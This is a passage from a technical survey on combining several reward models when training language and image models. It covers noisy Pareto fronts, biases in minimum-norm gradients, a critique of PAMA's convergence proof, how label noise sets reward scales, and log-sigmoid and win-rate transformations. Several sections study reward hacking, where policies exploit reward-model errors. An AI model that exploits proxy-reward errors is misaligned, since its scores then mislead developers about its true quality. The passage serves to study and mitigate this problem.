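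Ba and colleagues argue that exploitation comes from a loss of the form $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, where the constant $C$ is a single target for all prompts, even those whose rewards can't reach it. But a constant has no effect on the gradient, so the value of $C$ can't cause exploitation. A more plausible cause is that this loss has no point at which training should stop. Adding stopping points alone didn't help much, though. Training towards each reward's own bound for the prompt, without optimal transport, improved 28.25% of images on ICT and HP, about the same as the weighted sums.

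Removing weak reward models made a larger difference. With the fixed targets alone, 7.35% of images improved on all four rewards. When GPT-4o could also remove reward models, 14.89% improved on all four, including the two dropped from training, HPS and CLIP.

Three reward models not used in training give a partial view of the realised points. The weighted sum with equal weights raised the average of each of the four training rewards above the starting model's, so it dominates the starting model on those averages. Yet its average fell from 22.74 to 22.69 on PickScore and from 1.150 to 1.146 on ImageReward, two of the outside models, and rose slightly on the third, which scores aesthetics. PG-OT improved on all three. The differences are small and are reported without error margins.

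Human judgements also favour PG-OT. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's images to the starting model's 76% of the time, to the weighted sum's 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. This is good evidence that PG-OT's images are better overall, but the annotators judged fidelity to the prompt and visual appeal together, so the win rates can't show whether either got worse.

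### Matching demonstrations instead of maximising

If the trade-off that people want is hard to express in weights, a developer can point to examples of it. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to match the reward of a demonstration $y_d$ for the same prompt:

$$R_{\mathrm{CfD}}(x, y) = -\big(R(x, y) - R(x, y_d)\big)^2.$$

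With several rewards, the training penalty is the sum of the standardised gaps between the policy's score and the demonstration's on each reward. A score above the demonstration's is penalised as much as one equally far below it, so the policy gains nothing by pushing a reward past the demonstration's level.

Rita and colleagues tested a method called RCfD on summaries of Reddit posts, using a learned reward for quality and a second reward for brevity. The demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred. They first traced a Pareto front by training on weighted sums of the two rewards with different weights on brevity, and the demonstrations' average rewards lay on this front.

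| Policy | Quality reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 |
| RCfD, quality only | 4.17 | 138 |
| RCfD, quality and brevity | 4.23 | 39.4 |
| Weighted sum, tuned to match | 4.68 | 50.2 |

The policy in the second row had almost the same quality reward as the demonstrations but wrote summaries more than three times as long, so matching one score does not ensure that a policy matches the demonstrations in other ways. Adding the brevity reward corrected the length without any search over weights. A language model judge that took no part in training rated the last two policies on success, factuality, naturalness and verbosity. Both had the same total distance from the demonstrations' ratings, so RCfD's advantage here is that it needs less tuning.

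The test provides little evidence about protection against over-optimisation. When Rita and colleagues maximised the quality reward with no KL penalty, the judge still gave the summaries nearly perfect ratings for success, factuality and naturalness, and their main fault was verbosity. On a separate task of writing positive film reviews, the same approach produced near-maximal rewards but text with a naturalness rating close to zero. RCfD avoided the collapse on that task.

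A policy can match the demonstrations on proxy reward and still fall short on true reward. In the earlier example of a single reward with equal true and error variances, suppose people chose the demonstrations for their true quality, regardless of the proxy's errors. If the demonstrations average 1.41 on the true reward, they also average 1.41 on the proxy. Half of a tilted policy's proxy score comes from error, so a tilted policy with the same proxy average has a true reward of only 0.71. The reward model that favours length causes no such shortfall. When brevity is measured exactly, the two proxy rewards determine the two true rewards, so a policy that matches the demonstrations on both proxies also matches them on both true rewards.

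## Fronts estimated from noisy scores

Developers can only estimate the proxy front, because they measure each policy's average proxy reward on a limited number of prompts and responses, and the scorer may add randomness. The measured front consists of the policies that no other candidate dominates on these estimates. To isolate the effect of noise, we first assume that the reward models have no model error, so a policy's expected score is its true reward.

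### Why lucky policies stay on the front

Suppose ten policies are equally good, with a true reward of 0 on each of two objectives. The developer scores each policy once per objective, and every score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Rank the policies by their first score. The policy in place $i$ is on the measured front only if its second score is the highest among the top $i$ policies, since otherwise one of those above it dominates it. The second scores have nothing to do with the ranking, so the probability of this is $1/i$. The expected number of policies on the measured front is therefore

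$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10} = 2.93.$$

If ten identical policies are scored with independent standard normal noise on each objective, about three appear to dominate the rest. The best score on each objective is too high by 1.54 on average, which is the mean of the highest of ten such noise values. Over many repetitions, the policies on the measured front average 0.67 too high on each objective.

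With 100 identical policies, the expected number on the front rises to 5.19, and the best score on each objective is on average 2.51 too high. Adding a third objective to the original ten policies raises the expected number on the front to 5.06, because each policy has one more chance to get a high score from noise.

Noise matters less when the true values are far apart. But developers often trace a front with neighbouring weights or successive checkpoints of one training run, and the true values of these models can be so close that noise determines which ones stay on the estimated front.

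Hypervolume adds up the luck of the whole front. With the reference point at (−3, −3), the ten policies truly cover an area of 9. A point $(x, y)$ lies in the measured area if at least one policy scores above it on both objectives, so the expected area is

$$\int_{-3}^{\infty}\!\int_{-3}^{\infty} \Big(1 - \big(1 - Q(x)\,Q(y)\big)^{10}\Big)\, dx\, dy \approx 18.8,$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a single score exceeds $x$. Averaging 16 scores per policy and objective still leaves an expected area of 11.3. A training method can also gain hypervolume simply because its developer saved and scored more checkpoints.

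### Fresh scores and repeated scores

The simplest remedy is to choose the front using one set of scores and report a fresh set. In the example, the chosen policies' fresh scores average 0, as they should. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, recommend this separation for tuning training settings, using one part of the data to guide the search and the rest only for the final assessment. They also suggest finding the non-dominated candidates again on the held-out data, which brings back some of the bias. If three equally good policies remain, the highest of their fresh scores on each objective is on average 0.85 too high. A developer can avoid this by reporting the fresh scores of all the chosen policies, even those that now look dominated.

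Scoring the same responses again removes only the scorer's randomness. Suppose a developer uses $m$ prompts, $k$ responses to each and $s$ scorings of each response. The variance of a policy's average score is

$$\frac{v_{\text{prompt}}}{m} + \frac{v_{\text{response}}}{mk} + \frac{v_{\text{scorer}}}{mks}.$$

If all three variances in the numerators are 1, then 100 prompts with one response and one scoring each give a variance of 0.030. Scoring each response 16 times lowers it to 0.021, while using 400 prompts and scoring each response once lowers it to 0.0075. Giving every policy the same prompts also helps when comparing them, because prompts that are hard for all of them lower all their scores alike.

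A developer can save effort by repeating only the measurements that could change the front. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025), in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems*, study this with evolutionary algorithms, which create variations of the best candidates found so far. In these algorithms, a candidate with a single lucky score can stay on the front permanently and pass its settings on to later candidates. Budszuhn et al. estimate the probability that a candidate's average dominates some member of the front, and rescore the candidate only if this probability is neither very low nor very high. They calculate the probability by redrawing samples from the scores already observed (bootstrapping). If a candidate has only one score, they use the spread of other candidates' scores.

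Four approaches were tested on mathematical functions with added noise, with each one's settings chosen in a short trial. The table shows how often each approach ended with the largest hypervolume, calculated without noise.

| Approach | Normal noise | One-sided noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap rule | 28% | 33% |
| Other rules for choosing what to rescore | 27% | 5% |
| Same number of scores for every candidate | 14% | 45% |
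| Rolling tide, which keeps rescoring the front | 31% | 17% |

The one-sided noise could make a candidate look much worse than it was but only slightly better, so lucky scores needed little correction and it was usually best not to rescore. An average over many responses has roughly normal noise even if individual scores are skewed, so the first column is probably the better guide for comparing language models.

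### Measured fronts with the noise removed

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (Shir, Roslund and colleagues, 2011) compared measured fronts with the noise-free values of the same solutions. In one simulation, an algorithm set the phases of light passing through a row of slits to brighten two points on a screen. The noise disturbed the phases rather than the brightness readings, so this is not a pure case of scoring noise. The table shows the average hypervolume over 30 runs with ten slits and the strongest noise. The true front has a hypervolume of 0.475.

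| Algorithm | Measured front | Same solutions without noise |
|---|---|---|
| MO-CMA-ES | 0.472 | 0.447 |
| SMS-EMOA | 0.465 | 0.421 |
| NSGA-II | 0.428 | 0.382 |

MO-CMA-ES appeared to be within 1% of the optimum but was about 6% short. Random phase errors reduce the average brightness of a good solution by almost 5% at this noise level, so without selection the measured values would have been too low. Keeping the lucky measurements more than offset this reduction and made the measured values too high.

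The fronts could also look more varied than they were. On another test problem, MO-CMA-ES returned a front whose measured values were evenly spread, but the noise-free values fell into a few clusters. The algorithm had filled the front with near-copies of a few solutions, each with a different favourable measurement error. Successive checkpoints of a language model could make a front look varied in the same way.

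Shir and colleagues then tried rescoring the retained solutions. Rescoring every ten rounds gave the best noise-free fronts, while rescoring every round gave worse ones than never rescoring. They suggest that constant random changes in the scores disrupted the algorithm's choice of which solutions to keep.

### Averaging over possible fronts

If each candidate takes a full training run, a developer can test only a few. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. A common rule, expected hypervolume improvement, picks the candidate expected to add the most area to the current front. But if a lucky score has inflated the front, the rule undervalues candidates that would truly extend it. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*,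 found that noise led the rule to waste evaluations and produce clumped fronts.

Their alternative, noisy expected hypervolume improvement (NEHVI), does not commit to one front. It draws $N$ sets of plausible true values for the old and new candidates from the statistical model. For each set, it works out the front $\mathcal{P}_t$ of the old candidates and the area that a new candidate $x$ would add, then averages the results:

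$$\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{HVI}\big(f_t(x) \mid \mathcal{P}_t\big).$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the candidate's value in set $t$, and HVI is the added area. For example, suppose the reference point is (0, 0) and the only policy so far has a measured value of (2, 2), but its true value is equally likely to be (2, 2) or (0, 0). A new policy is certain to be worth (1, 1). It adds no area beyond the first policy's measured value, or beyond the average of its two possible values, which is (1, 1). Its NEHVI is 0.5, because it adds an area of 1 if the first policy's true value is (0, 0) and nothing if it is (2, 2).

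Daulton and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions, video-streaming controls and the design of a car frame. The tests with added noise used a standard deviation between 1% and 10% of each objective's range. NEHVI and a faster approximation did best, although a version that used average values for the old candidates came close when the methods tested one candidate at a time. Some earlier simulation studies had found no benefit in accounting for noise.

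The comparison used the hypervolume of each method's tested candidates, computed from noise-free values or, for video streaming, from a longer simulation. This measures whether a method found good candidates, but not whether a developer could identify them. The proposed method also assumes that errors average to zero. It would therefore treat a reward model's systematic bias as part of the objective and search for policies that exploit it.

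### Why noise biases minimum-norm gradients

Noise also affects training methods that combine a separate gradient for each reward. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of reward $i$. The minimum-norm method takes the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

$$d = \sum_i c_i g_i, \quad \text{with } c_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i c_i = 1 \text{ chosen to minimise } \Big\|\sum_i c_i g_i\Big\|^2.$$

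The set of all these weighted averages is the convex hull of the gradients. If $d = 0$, the policy is Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, a small step along $d$ raises every reward. This is because moving from $d$ a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards $g_i$ gives a vector that is still in the hull, so it can't be shorter than $d$. Its squared length differs from that of $d$ by $2\varepsilon\, d \cdot (g_i - d)$ plus a term in $\varepsilon^2$, so $d \cdot g_i$ must be at least $\|d\|^2$, which is positive.

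The argument requires exact gradients, but training estimates them from a batch of sampled responses. Suppose there is one parameter and both true gradients are 1. Each estimate is independently 3 or −1 with equal probability, so each is correct on average.

| First estimate | Second estimate | Minimum-norm step | Equal-weight step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
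| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Mean** | | **0.5** | **1** |

When the estimates disagree, the method puts three quarters of the weight on the −1 and a quarter on the 3, so they cancel. The weights depend on the same noise as the gradients and favour whichever estimate is closer to zero. Half the time, the method reports a Pareto-stationary point even though both rewards could still rise.

If large gradients are rare, the mean step can point the wrong way. For example, if each estimate is 9 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, it again averages 1, but the minimum-norm step is 9 in 4% of cases, −1 in 64% and 0 in the rest, for a mean of −0.28. Training would then lower both rewards on average, while equal weights would still give a mean step of 1. Tasks with rare successes could produce gradients like these.

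A developer can reduce the bias by averaging more estimates before choosing the weights. In the first example, averaging four estimates of each gradient raises the mean step only from 0.5 to 0.57, and averaging 100 raises it to about 0.89. The developer can also calculate the weights from one batch and apply them to the gradients from another. The weights are then independent of the noise they multiply, and the mean step is 1 in both examples. But if the true gradients differ, the mean step might not be the shortest vector in their hull, so it may lower one of the rewards.

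### What PAMA guarantees

PAMA, the method in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, works with advantages rather than comparing gradients with billions of entries. An advantage measures how far a response's reward exceeds what the policy was expected to earn. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses weights $c_i$ that minimise $\big(\sum_i c_i A_i\big)^2$, where $A_i$ is the advantage on reward $i$. Since no advantage is now negative, the minimum puts all the weight on the smallest. If this happens separately for each response, as the pseudocode suggests, training reinforces a response only when it beats expectations on every reward.

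According to the theorem, PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point if the rewards are bounded, the gradients change smoothly and the step size is at most $2/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradients can change. The proof assumes exact gradients, so it does not cover the noise bias. It also assumes that the gradients of all the rewards are multiples of one vector, which is true for a single response but not for an average over many.

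For example, suppose a policy gives three responses equal probability, and their rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The expected reward is (1, 1), and each response falls below it on at least one objective. The smallest advantage is therefore zero for every response, and PAMA applied to each response makes no update. But moving probability from the third response to the other two would raise both expected rewards, so the policy is not Pareto-stationary.

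The proof has another gap. The combined gradient is claimed to vanish because a sum of its squared lengths, each multiplied by a coefficient, is finite. These coefficients are zero for the reward with the smallest advantage, so this does not follow. A step size strictly below $2/\kappa$ would keep them positive and close the gap, but would not help in the three-response example.

Setting negative advantages to zero creates a separate bias from noise. A response that is exactly average on two rewards has a true advantage of zero on both. If each measured advantage has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller one has a mean of 0.12 after negative values are set to zero. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean is 0.23. PAMA therefore tends to favour responses with noisier scores.

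The experiments do not test the theorem. When LLaMA-2 7B had to write responses that were both harmless and long, PAMA scored 0.44 for harmlessness and 3.14 for length. A weighted sum scored −0.13 and 5.35, so neither method dominates the other. These results come from a single random seed. On the much smaller GPT-2, PAMA scored higher than the weighted sum on both sentiment and length.

### What more data guarantees

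Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, ask when good results on a sample imply good results in general. Suppose that, with high probability, the measured and true values of objective $i$ differ by at most $C_i$ for every available policy. Dividing the permitted probability of failure among the objectives is enough to make these bounds hold for all of them at once, and it increases each $C_i$ only slightly.

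The policy with the highest measured weighted sum then has a true sum at most $2\sum_i w_i C_i$ below the best possible, because its measured sum may be too high by up to $\sum_i w_i C_i$ and the best policy's may be too low by the same amount. This bound holds for all weights at once, so a developer can try any number of weightings without weakening it.

For every truly Pareto-optimal policy, the measured front is guaranteed to contain a policy that is at most $2C_i$ worse on each objective $i$. But the measured front may also contain policies that are far from any truly Pareto-optimal one. Súkeník and Lampert prove this with classifiers that predict coin flips. The simplest classifier is truly as accurate as any other, but more complex ones fit the sample better by chance and so appear on the measured front.

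The same thing can happen with response length. Suppose ten policies have equal true quality but different lengths, which the developer measures exactly. Only the shortest is truly Pareto-optimal. With the policies ranked from shortest to longest, the policy in place $i$ is on the measured front if its quality score is the highest among the first $i$. The expected number of policies on the front is therefore again 2.93, and the longest policy is on it 10% of the time. Averaging more scores shrinks the apparent differences in quality, but it doesn't reduce this number while any noise remains. The developer has to treat differences within the noise as ties. A weighted sum reduces the problem, because it accepts extra length only if the measured gain in quality outweighs it.

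The guarantee works in both directions if the front is ray complete. When each objective is written as a loss to reduce, this means the front contains a point for every possible ratio between the losses. Súkeník and Lampert don't expect most real problems to meet this condition, which fails, for instance, if one loss can never get close to zero.

The number of samples needed depends on how many policies the guarantee has to cover. For $M$ fixed policies and $K$ objectives with scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that

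$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2MK/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent prompts, with one response from each policy, are enough to bring every average within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For ten policies, two objectives, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 1,340 prompts. Covering 1,000 policies takes only about 2,260, but reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for the original ten takes about 33,400. The prompts must not have influenced training or the choice of policies.

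Learning good trade-offs from labelled data takes far more data. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (Wegel, So and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that must serve $K$ objectives, each with its own data. Let $d$ be the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Finding a classifier within $\varepsilon$ of the best for each weighted sum of the objectives takes a total number of labels proportional to $Kd/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. No method can use substantially fewer labels in general, even given the best classifier for each objective and unlimited unlabelled data.

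For some measures of error, including squared error and cross-entropy, fewer labels are enough. A developer can fit a simple model to each objective's labels, use these models to label more data, and learn the trade-offs from that data. The number of human labels needed then depends on the complexity of the single-objective models, while the complexity of the trade-offs affects only how much unlabelled data is needed.

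### When the policy leaves the data

Preference training uses reward models in a similar way, but Wegel and colleagues assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the labelled data, and Súkeník and Lampert also assume a fixed distribution. Training a language model changes the responses that the reward model has to score, because the language model writes them, whereas a classifier's predictions do not change which inputs it receives.

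Suppose a reward model is exact except for one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses, which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error on the starting policy's responses is 0.01. If those 10 points are enough to beat any other response, best-of-1,000 sampling selects an overrated response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 63% of the time. The average error is then 6.3, although the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 5.9. The guarantee of a small average error still holds for the starting policy's responses, but the new policy mostly gives responses that the starting policy rarely gives. Retraining the reward model between rounds can restore the guarantee, but only until further training moves the policy again.

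Scoring fresh responses from the trained policy avoids this problem, because the sample comes from the policy being measured. But the average score converges on the proxy reward rather than the true reward. In the earlier example of a helpfulness reward model that favours long answers, putting all the weight on helpfulness gives proxy rewards of 2.24 for helpfulness and −0.89 for brevity, while putting two thirds of the weight on helpfulness gives 2.00 and 0.00. The second policy is better on both true rewards. Suppose helpfulness scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and brevity scores are exact. If the developer scores each policy once, there is a 37% chance that the second gets the higher helpfulness score and so correctly appears to dominate the first. If the developer averages 100 scores for each policy, that chance falls below 0.1%.

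## What a weight means on a learned reward scale

A developer who gives two learned rewards equal weights may not be treating them equally, even with unlimited labels and noiseless scores. The scale of a learned reward depends on how consistently annotators labelled the responses, and its zero point is arbitrary.

### How label noise sets the scale

Annotators do not always prefer the response with the higher true reward. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model this by adding random noise to each true reward before the annotator compares them. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by a noise scale $q$. The difference between two standard Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so

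$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{q}\right).$$

The labels determine only the ratio of the true reward gap to the noise scale $q$, because multiplying the true rewards and $q$ by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. The usual Bradley–Terry fit assumes $q = 1$, so the fitted gap is the true gap divided by the actual $q$.

Suppose one response is better than another by 1 point of helpfulness, and the noise scale for helpfulness is 0.5. About 88% of annotators prefer the more helpful one, and the fitted gap is 2. Another pair differs by 1 point of harmlessness, where the noise scale is 2. Only 62% prefer the less harmful one, and the fitted gap is 0.5. With equal weights, a true point of helpfulness counts four times as much as a true point of harmlessness. Training would favour a response that gains 1 point of helpfulness and loses 3 points of harmlessness, because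 the fitted scores change by +2 and −1.5.

Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would restore equal treatment, but the developer can't calculate them from these labels because nobody observes the noise scales. With enough labels, each fitted reward is an exact multiple of its true reward, so unreliability doesn't justify the low effective weight on harmlessness. That weight may be low only because people disagree more about what is harmful.

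Perfectly consistent labels would make the scale even less meaningful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, whereas comparisons with logistic noise also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If no labels conflict, a larger fitted gap always makes the labels more probable, so the scale depends on when the developer stops training the reward model or how strongly training penalises large values.

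Pooling annotators with different noise levels causes a different distortion. Suppose half have a noise scale of 0.5 and half have a scale of 2. In a model fitted to their pooled labels, a true gap of 1 becomes 1.11 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.79, so no single factor converts fitted gaps into true ones. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers often give each annotator a separate reliability parameter. A single parameter can't describe an annotator whose reliability varies by topic.

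Extra information can sometimes determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response, which they convert into a margin. In their model, each comparison has a score equal to the true gap minus the margin, divided by $q$. Suppose the margin is 1 for $a$ over $b$, for $b$ over $c$ and for $a$ over $c$. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the last cancels the rewards and leaves $-1/q$, which gives the scale. If the margin for $a$ over $c$ were 2, the result would be zero for every $q$. Because a single pair never determines the scale and most prompts in their data have only one, Khorasani and colleagues train a network to predict the scale from the prompt. They warn that its output may reflect other errors as well as annotation noise.

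### Which combination rules survive

Suppose label noise changes each reward by a single positive factor $a_i$, and let $c_i(x)$ be the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The fitted reward is then $\hat r_i(x, y) = a_i r_i(x, y) + c_i(x)$, and the weighted sum is

$$\sum_i w_i \hat r_i(x, y) = \sum_i w_i a_i r_i(x, y) + \sum_i w_i c_i(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it can't affect which policy maximises the sum, with or without a KL penalty. The factors $a_i$ can, because they multiply the weights.

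Other rules depend on the constants. The table lists the response each rule selects from the earlier responses A, B and C, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Adding 1 to all three scores on one objective would not change the probability of any comparison outcome.

| Rule | Original scores | Helpfulness + 1 | Harmlessness + 1 | Helpfulness × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
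| Weighted sum, 0.4 and 0.6 | B | B | B | A |
| Lower of the two scores | C | B | A | C |
| Product of the two scores | C | B | A | C |
| Helpfulness if harmlessness is at least 0.3, otherwise 0 | C | C | A | C |

The rule in the last row is a gate, which counts one reward only if another passes a threshold. Adding 1 to the harmlessness reward lets the dangerous answer A through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is acceptable, so a safety gate needs a calibration step. A developer could, for example, label responses "safe" or "unsafe" and fit the probability of "safe" as a function of the score.

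Doubling helpfulness affects only the weighted sum in this example, but in other cases it can also change which response has the higher minimum. For example, a response scoring (0.4, 0.4) has a higher minimum than one scoring (0.3, 1) on the original scale, but a lower one after helpfulness doubles. Rescaling doesn't change how the product ranks responses as long as all scores are positive. Adding constants to the rewards doesn't affect Chebyshev scalarisation, because they raise the best achievable value and the policy's value equally, but rescaling a reward changes its effective weight.

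### The same front with different weights

A positive factor and a constant don't change which of two policies scores higher on an objective. Dominance is therefore the same on the fitted rewards as on the true ones, and so is the set of Pareto-optimal policies within a given KL budget. Only the policy that a particular weight selects changes. In the example with factors of 2 and 0.5, a fitted weight of $w$ on helpfulness acts as a true weight of

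$$\frac{2w}{2w + 0.5(1 - w)} = \frac{4w}{1 + 3w}.$$

The nine weights in a sweep from 0.1 to 0.9 then correspond to true weights from 0.31 to 0.97, and seven of them favour helpfulness. With $\beta$ fixed, rescaling also changes how far each policy moves from the starting policy.

This invariance fails if the noise scale varies by prompt. Suppose the policy can give either a helpful or a safe response to each of two equally common prompts. The safe response is worth 1 point of harmlessness on both prompts, while the helpful one is worth 2 points of helpfulness on the first and 1 on the second. If the noise scales for helpfulness are 2 and 0.5, the fitted helpfulness values are 1 and 2, which reverses their order. With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, and exact harmlessness scores, training chooses the safe response to the first prompt and the helpful one to the second.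 The average true rewards are then 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. The opposite choices would raise helpfulness to 1 and leave harmlessness at 0.5, so the trained policy is dominated even though both reward models rank the responses to each prompt correctly.

### Standardising the rewards

Developers usually notice the problem when rewards have different ranges. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines rubric items scored 0 or 1 with the unbounded outputs of a reward model, which would dominate a plain sum. To prevent this, it subtracts a fixed mean from each reward and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation, both measured on a reference set.

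Standardising removes the effect of a uniform noise scale. The fitted gap is $\Delta r / q$ and the fitted standard deviation is $\mathrm{sd}(r)/q$, so dividing one by the other cancels $q$. This works only if the developer measures the spread among responses to the same prompt, because across prompts the arbitrary constants would add to the spread. After standardising, a weight applies to standard deviations rather than points. If the starting policy's responses have a standard deviation of 1 point in helpfulness but only 0.1 in harmlessness, because nearly all of them are safe, equal weights make a true point of harmlessness count ten times as much as a true point of helpfulness.

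*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) recomputes each reward's spread for every batch during training, while *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) avoids scaling rewards separately because doing so changes their effective weights and can alter rankings.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) replace the arbitrary zero with a reference response. They call a response good on objective $i$ if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. The response's margin $m_i$ is its fitted reward minus that of the reference. The constant for the prompt cancels, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that the response is good is $\sigma(m_i)$.

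The goal is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, Bayes' rule says that this is the starting policy's distribution of responses, given that the response is good. The KL-penalised optimum for a reward $u$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u/\beta}$, matches this goal if $u = \log P(\text{good})$. With several objectives, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on different objectives are independent. The probability of being good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is

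$$u(x, y) = \sum_i \log \sigma(m_i).$$

| Margins over the reference | Plain sum | Probability of good on each | Probability of good on both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | 98%, 12% | 12% | −2.15 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 73%, 73% | 53% | −0.63 |

The two responses have equal plain sums, but the balanced response has a higher transformed sum. If the starting policy gives both the same probability, the optimal policy for the transformed sum at $\beta = 1$ makes the balanced response 4.6 times as likely as the other.

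The slope of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, which acts as a weight that varies with each response. If a response has margins of 4 on one objective and −2 on another, the slopes are 0.018 and 0.88, so a small gain on the weaker objective counts about 49 times as much. The diminishing slope also reduces the policy's incentive to reach very high scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw rewards multiplies the relative probability of the slightly better response by 10. The transformation reduces this factor to 1.01.

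The independence assumption may be wrong. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two objectives, the formula gives a 25% chance that it is good on both, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 50%. The transformation also doesn't remove the dependence on scale. Suppose A, B and C have margins equal to their scores in the table of combination rules. The transformed sums are −1.01 for A and B and −1.03 for C, so C loses. If more consistent labels made every margin four times as large, C would win with −0.37, against −0.71 for A and B. At that scale, C also beats the even mixture of A and B on both transformed averages, although the mixture still dominates C on the original rewards.

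Like the weights, the choice of reference affects how much training favours each objective. A lower reference for one objective makes its transformed reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others.

### Tests of the transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a larger reward model, fitted to the same preference data, to measure how often responses beat the starting policy's median on both objectives. The sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every KL divergence they tested. They attribute the gain at low divergence, where they expect little over-optimisation, to better balance between the objectives. At high divergence, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

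They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately, for helpfulness only. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to training, as the theory predicts, because the reference is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than training on raw rewards. This is direct evidence that the reward scale's arbitrary zero matters once the transformation is nonlinear.

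A later test of a single reward was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained the language model Gemma2-2B with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table shows length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the data.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
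|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the margin | 47.6% |
| Raw reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the margin | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented most of the collapse, but the model was still slightly worse after training than before. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded so that PPO can estimate expected returns reliably. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of zero but no lower bound, whereas the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. In further experiments, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which makes no such estimates. These experiments did not test how either transformation combines several objectives.

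### Win rates instead of scores

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, use win rates to combine rewards for image generators. Their method, CaPO, generates 16 images per prompt with the starting model and replaces each image's reward with its average predicted win rate against the other 15:

$$R_{\mathrm{ca}}(y_i) = \frac{1}{N - 1} \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big).$$

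It then averages these win rates over the reward models. This gives the expected share of objectives on which the image beats another sample, with no assumption of independence. But it protects weak objectives less than the log-sigmoid does, because once an image is almost certain to lose on one objective, doing even worse there barely lowers its win rate. Against a single reference, margins of (1, −5) give a total of 0.74 expected wins, compared with 0.24 for (−2, −2). The log-sigmoid sum ranks (−2, −2) higher, at −4.25 against −5.32.

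A constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels in the win rate, but the scale of the rewards still matters. If two images differ by 0.1 on one reward and 5 on another, the predicted win rates are 52% and 99%, so the reward with the wider range has more influence. One of the three reward models, VQAscore, outputs a probability that the image matches the prompt rather than a Bradley–Terry reward. Lee and colleagues convert its scores into win rates using a formula with an adjustable exponent.

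CaPO also takes preferred images from those that no other image for the prompt dominates, and rejected images from the lower Pareto front. The selection depends only on how each reward model ranks the images, so adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it doesn't change the selection. Training then fits the difference in average win rate between the preferred and rejected images.

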